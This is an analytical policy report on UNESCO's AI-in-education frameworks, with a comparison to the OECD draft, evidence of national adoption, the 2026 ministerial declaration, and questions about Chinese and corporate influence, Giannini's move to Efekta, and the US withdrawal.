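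Miao proposes criterion-referenced assessment, which compares each pupil with a fixed standard rather than with other pupils, and realistic tasks that reveal "latent competencies" as well as visible performance. These principles are sound, but his model for assessing teachers at the second level, Deepen, lists the grading criteria for all five competencies as "to be defined". He leaves it to countries to adapt the competencies to their own conditions and write the assessments, so two countries could both report that their teachers had reached Deepen and mean quite different things. Until countries agree on criteria, the levels are more useful for planning courses than for comparing people.

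The evidence Miao presents for the choice of dimensions is also thin. He shows how policy-makers and curriculum developers "validated" them. For the teacher framework, each of the five dimensions received between 18% and 21% of the responses, and "other" received 2%. For the student framework, each of the four dimensions received between 19% and 27%. We would expect such even shares if most people had ticked everything. The shares suggest that officials saw no obvious gap, but they are not evidence that pupils or teachers can learn what is in the grids or that learning it changes how they use AI.

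### The OECD and European Commission's version

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the European Commission published a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools in May 2025. It has 22 competences in four domains: engaging with AI, creating with AI, managing AI and designing AI. Like UNESCO's student framework, it combines knowledge, skills and attitudes, and it addresses ethics.

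The two frameworks differ most in how they treat building AI tools. In the draft, "creating with AI" means using AI in creative work and problem-solving, and only the design domain covers how AI systems are made. UNESCO expects pupils at its Create level to make and adapt AI tools themselves. The draft also has no sequence of levels comparable to UNESCO's, and no counterpart for teachers.

The OECD and UNESCO also differ on measurement. The OECD plans to test media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds, so it has to turn at least some of its competences into questions with agreed scoring. UNESCO has left that to countries. Tests tend to cover what is easy to score, so not having to write one gives UNESCO some advantage with goals such as citizenship. But a ministry that wants to know whether its pupils are learning anything will probably find out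 sooner from PISA than from UNESCO's framework.

The draft looks like the easier starting point for most schools because it stays closer to what pupils already do with AI. UNESCO's frameworks offer more to a country that wants to train its teachers at the same time or plan advanced courses.

### What Miao has changed since 2024

In Hong Kong, Miao presented the same 12 student and 15 teacher competencies for schools as in 2024, along with new versions for universities. The version for university teachers adds a dimension on AI for research, which runs from finding ideas through data analysis to making discoveries. The version for university students replaces AI system design with "AI tool design", and its middle level aims for students to use AI safely and fluently in a particular field.

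He supported the university work with a survey of 1,178 university teachers in 68 countries, who evaluated the teacher framework's competencies and the new research ones. The percentages presumably show how many approved of each. Approval was highest for ethics and lowest for using AI to transform the profession. But most of the competencies in the new version have different names from the ones the teachers rated:

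| Competency the teachers rated | Rating | Competency in the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | 97% | Embodied explainability |
| Safe and responsible use | 97% | Reflexive compliance |
| Co-creating ethical rules | 95.6% | Co-governance of AI |
| Creating with AI | 87.5% | Human-led co-creation |
| AI for professional transformation | 80.1% | Cross-phase professional diagnostics |

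Almost any teacher would approve of "ethical principles", but it is much less clear that 97% would approve of "embodied explainability" or know what it meant. The survey therefore supports the general direction but not the new wording.

Miao did not revise the school frameworks to cover AI agents, and his slides do not mention them. However, he describes AI as a "human-like actor" and puts the relationship between teacher, student and AI at the core of education, so he no longer treats AI simply as a tool. He also thinks AI is far from mature enough for schools, because safe general models, specialised tools and skilful users are all lacking. He considers it "anti-educational" to promote AI in schools without first building competency.

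Parts of the existing grids apply to agents, since human accountability matters more when software can submit coursework or send messages in a pupil's name. But a pupil who uses an agent also needs to know what to delegate, which permissions to give, how to check the work and when to stop the agent. The closest goal in the student framework, reconfiguring or shutting down a system, sits under system design in the elective Create level. The OECD and Commission's draft is somewhat better, since its domain on managing AI covers delegating tasks to it. UNESCO could close much of the gap without a new grid by moving the skill of supervising and stopping an AI system to the level expected of all pupils.

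## Have governments acted on this work, and how independent is it?

UNESCO's work on AI has clearly reached education ministries, but it is harder to establish whether they did anything differently as a result. The best evidence would be a national curriculum, teacher standard or regulation that cites a UNESCO text and takes something specific from it, such as the minimum age of 13 or the three levels of the teacher framework. A policy's later date doesn't prove UNESCO's influence, because ChatGPT gave every ministry a reason to act. Similar content doesn't prove it either, because the OECD, the European Union and the Council of Europe also call for human control, transparency and protection of children's data.

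### Downloads, citations and seminars

In his May 2026 slides, Miao ranks his unit's publications by popularity, presumably by downloads from UNESCO's online library. Two of them, apparently the two competency frameworks, held first and second place for 18 months. Another, apparently the 2023 guidance, was first for a year and third for 18 months, and has more than 1,300 citations. A fourth, probably the 2021 policy guidance, has been in the top ten for over three years and has more than 1,800 citations. The periods suggest that the frameworks overtook the 2023 guidance in 2024.

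These are high numbers for policy documents. But most citations come from researchers, and a download could come from a minister, a student or a consultant. The figures show that people who work on AI in education know the texts, but they don't show whether governments follow them.

The seminars are better evidence because UNESCO aimed them at officials. It held five two-day seminars between April 2024 and December 2025: one for the Arab states, two for Africa (in different languages), one for Latin America and the Caribbean, and one for Asia and the Pacific. Some were online and others were partly or wholly in person, in Dakar and Montevideo. Miao says they trained more than 1,500 policy-makers, about a dozen per country, from around 130 countries, or two thirds of UNESCO's membership. Few other organisations could bring together that many countries on this subject. UNESCO held the first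 seminar some months before it launched the frameworks, so those participants can only have worked with drafts.

UNESCO has also opened a regional observatory on AI in education for Latin America and the Caribbean. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches regional observatory on AI in education in Latin America* (2026), it started work in Santiago on 14 April 2026 and should help governments respond to poor learning results and the rapid spread of AI tools. It is too new to have had much effect.

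### What countries have adopted

Miao's strongest claim is that over 50 countries are "developing or completing" national AI competency frameworks, which would be far more than the small numbers in UNESCO's earlier surveys. But "developing" could mean anything from a first committee meeting to a nearly finished text. Miao also doesn't say how many of these countries used UNESCO's competencies and how many wrote their own.

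Miao's most specific examples come from China. In March 2025 the province of Guangdong, which has more than 120 million people, issued an AI competency framework for students, another for teachers, and guidelines for school AI curricula. UNESCO had published its own student and teacher frameworks six months earlier, and Miao presents Guangdong's as an example of the local frameworks he recommends. The province probably borrowed the idea of pairing the two from UNESCO, but the timing and format don't prove it.

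Beijing's curriculum guidelines of June 2025 are weaker evidence of UNESCO's influence. They overlap a good deal with UNESCO's student framework, but China's national standards for upper secondary schools included an AI module years before that framework existed, and Miao had worked on the Chinese curriculum. Some of the shared ideas may well have come to UNESCO from China. Miao also connects his advice on validating AI tools to PolarisEDU, a Beijing "sandbox" for testing language models made for education, but this shows that the two share an aim more than that one borrowed a rule from the other.

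Egypt and Brazil have received direct help from the Digital Transformation Collaborative, a group of UNESCO's partners that helps governments plan their use of technology in education. According to SUFE's *The Digital Transformation Collaborative in action*, the group usually assesses how advanced a country's systems are, using a UNESCO framework with six pillars, and then holds workshops to turn the results into priorities. Egypt's priorities were sustainable ways to provide connectivity and better platforms for learning, teacher support and management. In Brazil, the discussions covered national quality standards for digital resources, among other things. Egypt therefore used UNESCO's assessment method, and Brazil received at least advice. This is useful help with digital education in general, but it is not the same as adopting UNESCO's rules on AI.

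### The 2026 declaration

On 8 September 2026, the first day of UNESCO's Digital Learning Week in Paris, ministers and their representatives at a round table adopted a declaration on safeguarding education as a common good in the age of AI. It contains ministers' most specific commitments so far. The week's theme was "Facts. Frictions. Frontiers", according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO’s 2026 Digital Learning Week to Take Place in Paris*.

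Reports differ on how many countries took part. 穆, citing UNESCO's website, gives 23. Panamá América's *Países de Unesco se comprometen a vigilar el uso de IA* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, gives 25, including Brazil, the United Kingdom, Egypt and Honduras. On either count, only about one in eight member states joined.

Most of the eight priorities have a clear ancestor in UNESCO's earlier advice:

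| Priority in the 2026 declaration | Closest earlier advice |
|---|---|
| Set public-interest conditions for using AI, including auditable systems and portable data | 2019: AI should be open to audit |
| Teach students and teachers critical digital, media and AI literacy | 2024: both competency frameworks |
| Train teachers before developing, deploying or using AI | 2024: training is a precondition for effective AI in education |
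| Match AI to children's age and development | 2023: no independent conversations with AI under 13 |
| Govern education data, including data that AI systems derive from users | 2019 and 2023: data protection laws |
| Require inclusive and multilingual design | 2024: check whether training data represent users' languages and cultures |
| Assess the full cost before adopting a system | "Cost and sustainability" in UNESCO's digital framework |
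| Build the capacity to evaluate, monitor and, if necessary, stop using AI systems | 2023: regulators should assess AI before and during use |

The declaration is most original on costs. According to GovTech, UNESCO had already made "cost and sustainability" one of five pillars of its plan for digital education. The ministers went into much more detail, and want to count connectivity, hardware, local adaptation, teacher training, exchange-rate risk and the cost of leaving a system. The last two matter a great deal to poorer countries. If a ministry pays for an AI tutor in dollars and its own currency falls, the price can rise by a third, and if the ministry cannot move its data elsewhere, it may have to keep paying.

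This is also why the ability to stop using a system depends partly on portable data. A system is much harder to switch off when it holds three years of pupils' records in a format that no other product can read, or when teachers have built their lessons around it. A ministry that wants a real option to stop needs to negotiate it before signing the contract.

The priorities are also better suited to the people who adopted them. Most of the seven steps in the 2023 guidance needed action by a parliament or another ministry, but an education minister can set conditions for buying software, estimate its costs and train teachers. The declaration could therefore be more effective than the guidance, though it is shorter and equally non-binding.

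It still lacks some of what made the earlier advice usable. The priority on children's age, as 穆 summarises it, specifies no age, so companies and schools would have to interpret it themselves. None of the eight priorities is specifically about AI agents, although the power to stop a system clearly applies to them. Still, the ministers had moved some way since the previous year's conference. UN DESA's *UNESCO’s Digital Learning Week 2025* records that leaders there agreed that AI in education should be human-centred, equitable, safe and ethical. It is fairly easy to check whether a contract includes exit costs, but difficult to check whether a country has kept that earlier promise.

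### The consultation

UNESCO ran a public consultation on education in the age of AI, with responses due by 15 October. It published background papers on education as a common good, digital and AI sovereignty, age-appropriate AI, learners' safety, procurement, total cost of ownership and explainable AI. Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, publicised the consultation on 17 September, four weeks before the deadline. In *Global consultation on education in the age of AI*, Downes (2026) complained about the short time for comments and had not yet managed to read the papers.

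Several of the themes match priorities that ministers had already adopted on 8 September, so responses that arrived in October could not influence the declaration. They could still affect how UNESCO turns it into detailed advice, much of which is unsettled. For example, the ministers agreed to assess total cost, but a small ministry will need a way to estimate, before buying a product, how much it would cost to stop using it.

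### China as a partner

China has continued to work with UNESCO since the 2019 conference. It co-organised a later forum on AI as a common good, where about 74 people spoke, including 17 ministers or vice-ministers, according to GESS Education's *UNESCO Forum on AI and Education engages International Partners*. In May 2026, China signed a new agreement with UNESCO. That month UNESCO's Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, spoke at a conference in Hangzhou where the organisers launched a global AI education service platform. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, quotes him as looking forward to "deepening educational cooperation with China" and calling for attention to ethical safety.

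That June, UNESCO-ICHEI, a higher education centre in Shenzhen that works under UNESCO's auspices, convened a summit on AI and talent with two UNESCO offices and a local university (UNESCO-ICHEI, 2026). Universities, international organisations and companies took part. In August, UNESCO's Institute for Information Technologies in Education and Beijing Normal University held the Global Smart Education Conference. Xinhua's *AI should help ensure equal learning opportunities* (2026) reports that China's vice-minister of education, Ren Youqun, called there for international work on teachers' digital skills. Qian Tang, a former head of UNESCO's Education Sector, co-chaired the conference, and the present head, Chen Qun, sent a video address. Qianlong, a Beijing news site, summarises Chen's priorities as the safe and effective use of AI, the widening gaps in access to it, and better learning results.

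A government that pays for conferences can help choose the speakers, agenda and examples, and officials who built their careers in its school system may find its solutions natural. China also sells educational technology abroad and has its own views on how states should govern AI. Some of this has probably affected the discussion.

UNESCO can reasonably reply that somebody has to host these meetings, that China has more experience than most countries of teaching AI in schools, and that international civil servants may not take instructions from their own governments. The published advice also seems less influenced by China than one might expect. Miao and Holmes took the EU's data protection regulation as their main legal model in 2023, along with the risk categories of its AI Act. UNESCO's advice became more cautious between 2019 and 2023, while the Chinese government has continued to press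 for AI throughout its education system.

Chinese influence is easier to see in the choice of examples. Miao's slides rely heavily on examples from China, but that is a weakness in one official's presentation. To show that China had changed a UNESCO text, a critic would need evidence such as an earlier draft, a record of comments, or a passage that serves Chinese interests and has no better explanation.

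### Companies as partners

Technology companies also take part in UNESCO's education work. Huawei has funded UNESCO's "open schools" project, which began in Egypt, Ethiopia and Ghana and helps schools combine classroom teaching with learning at home. Microsoft and Google are members of the Global Education Coalition, which UNESCO set up during the COVID-19 pandemic. The coalition's 2026 meeting focused on how digital transformation can produce "tangible social and economic returns" as AI reshapes the world, according to *The "People" Side of Systems Change* (2026) by Digital Promise, an American non-profit member.

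That question more or less assumes that the returns exist. A different group might have asked first whether schools should buy less technology. Companies join a coalition on digital education when they think digital education is a good idea, so this kind of influence can arise without anyone behaving badly.

UNESCO can reply that poor countries need equipment and internet connections that its budget cannot provide, and that it can hardly set expectations for companies without talking to them. Its 2023 guidance gave providers more duties than any other group, which would be surprising if companies had controlled the text. The arrangement would be easier to trust if UNESCO published, with each piece of advice, the names of the companies that commented on it and what they asked for.

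### Giannini's move to Efekta

Giannini's new job raises the most serious question about any one person's independence. Harvard Graduate School of Education lists her as President of Government Relations and Research at Efekta Education, a spin-off of the language-school company EF Education First. Efekta sells English teaching with an AI assistant, and its customers include public school systems. She joined the company at most five months after leaving UNESCO, since she had the job by the time a conference in Accra began on 3 June 2026. The conference organisers, eLearning Africa, still put "UNESCO" under her name, above a biography that describes her new post.

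The general rules allow such a move. Under the Standards of Conduct for the International Civil Service, the UN system's code of ethics, former officials should not take improper advantage of their old positions, for example by using confidential information, but there is no general waiting period. "Improper" is vague here, because anyone who has run UNESCO's education programme for eight years will know many of the ministers Efekta would like to sell to, and those contacts are presumably part of what makes a former head of sector valuable.

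Efekta's business is also close to a use that UNESCO described as promising in 2023, the AI coach for practising a language, which could suggest a conflict of interest. There is no sign that a future employer influenced that passage or Giannini's own 2023 articles, in which she asked governments to slow companies down. Miao and Holmes wrote the passage more than two years before Giannini changed jobs, and they attached conditions that make such a product harder to sell.

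The concern is therefore mostly about the future. Giannini argued in 2023 that companies could not vet their own AI tools because they had a conflict of interest. By the same argument, ministries should treat Efekta's research on its own products as evidence from a seller. Her job at Efekta combines that research with government relations. Chen's staff could help by recording their contacts with her about anything Efekta might sell.

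### Too favourable or too restrictive?

Most academic critics think UNESCO is too favourable towards AI. In *Prophets of progress*, Xiao and Bozkurt (2025) accuse leading global agencies of making "enchanted determinism" about AI in education seem natural. This is the belief that AI is almost magical and can't be fully explained, yet is reliable enough to shape the future whatever people do. In *Shaping Minds, Shaping Machines*, a master's thesis from the University of Groningen, Zdravkov (2025) argues that UNESCO itself presents AI as a fix for problems that come from deeper inequalities.

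The 2019 Beijing Consensus deserves this criticism because its recommendations went well beyond the evidence. The criticism fits the later work less well. UNESCO's 2025 anthology, *AI and the future of education: Disruptions, dilemmas and directions*, includes authors who doubt the whole enterprise of AI in education. A sceptic could answer that publishing doubts means little if the seminars and partnerships continue regardless.

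*Artificial intelligence as a site of global educational governance*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Education Policy*, discusses that gap between words and actions in a critical reflection on UNESCO's role. It draws on theories of global governance, critical studies of education policy, critiques of AI ethics, and Michel Foucault's idea of "governmentality", which is roughly that institutions steer people through norms and expertise as well as through commands. Downes (2026) compares the article to a jigsaw puzzle because it assembles these perspectives instead of following one line of argument. The article applies them to UNESCO's work in observing trends, building governments' capacity and setting norms.

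Its main finding is a "structural decoupling" between UNESCO's stated commitments and how it carries out policy. In Downes's reading, UNESCO should be supporting development and human rights but may see AI in education partly as a chance to strengthen its own role in governance. Scapin (2026), who coordinates educational technology at a Montreal college, summarises the tensions between human rights principles, member states' priorities, rapid digital change and the influence of large technology companies.

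UNESCO plausibly has something to gain, because an agency that cannot give orders depends on ministries wanting its advice, and a new technology that worries ministers increases that demand. But this would give UNESCO a reason to exaggerate AI's dangers as well as its benefits. Theories of this kind can help explain why an organisation might drift from its principles, but they can't by themselves show that a particular company or government caused the drift. Some of the gap exists because UNESCO writes advice and member states decide whether to carry it out.

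The opposite criticism comes more from governments and the technology industry than from education researchers, and it is mostly about AI rules in general. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to control AI centrally. For schools, the argument would be that national approval and age checks delay tools that could help pupils now, especially where there are too few teachers, and that large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. The concern about delay is serious, but UNESCO cannot control anything centrally, and in its 2023 guidance it explicitly asked regulators to leave room for local innovation.

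### Losing the United States

The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO, and its withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026. The State Department accused UNESCO of promoting divisive social and cultural causes and objected to its admission of Palestine. It did not give AI in education as a reason.

UNESCO can manage the loss of US money. The US owes 22% of members' compulsory dues, but UNESCO also raises a lot from voluntary contributions, and Audrey Azoulay, then its Director-General, put the American share of the total budget at 8%. She said at the time that UNESCO was not planning layoffs. If the Education Sector bore a proportionate share of the loss, it would have to cut its spending by about 8%, though El-Enany and the governing bodies could protect AI work or cut it further.

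UNESCO's independence depends more on the kind of money it receives than on the amount. Compulsory dues pay for permanent staff and for work that no donor has asked for, such as a review that might annoy a company. Donors usually specify what their voluntary contributions are for. Without the US, China will again be the largest payer of compulsory dues, as it was before the US rejoined in 2023, and the Education Sector will have more reason to accept projects that governments and companies offer to fund.
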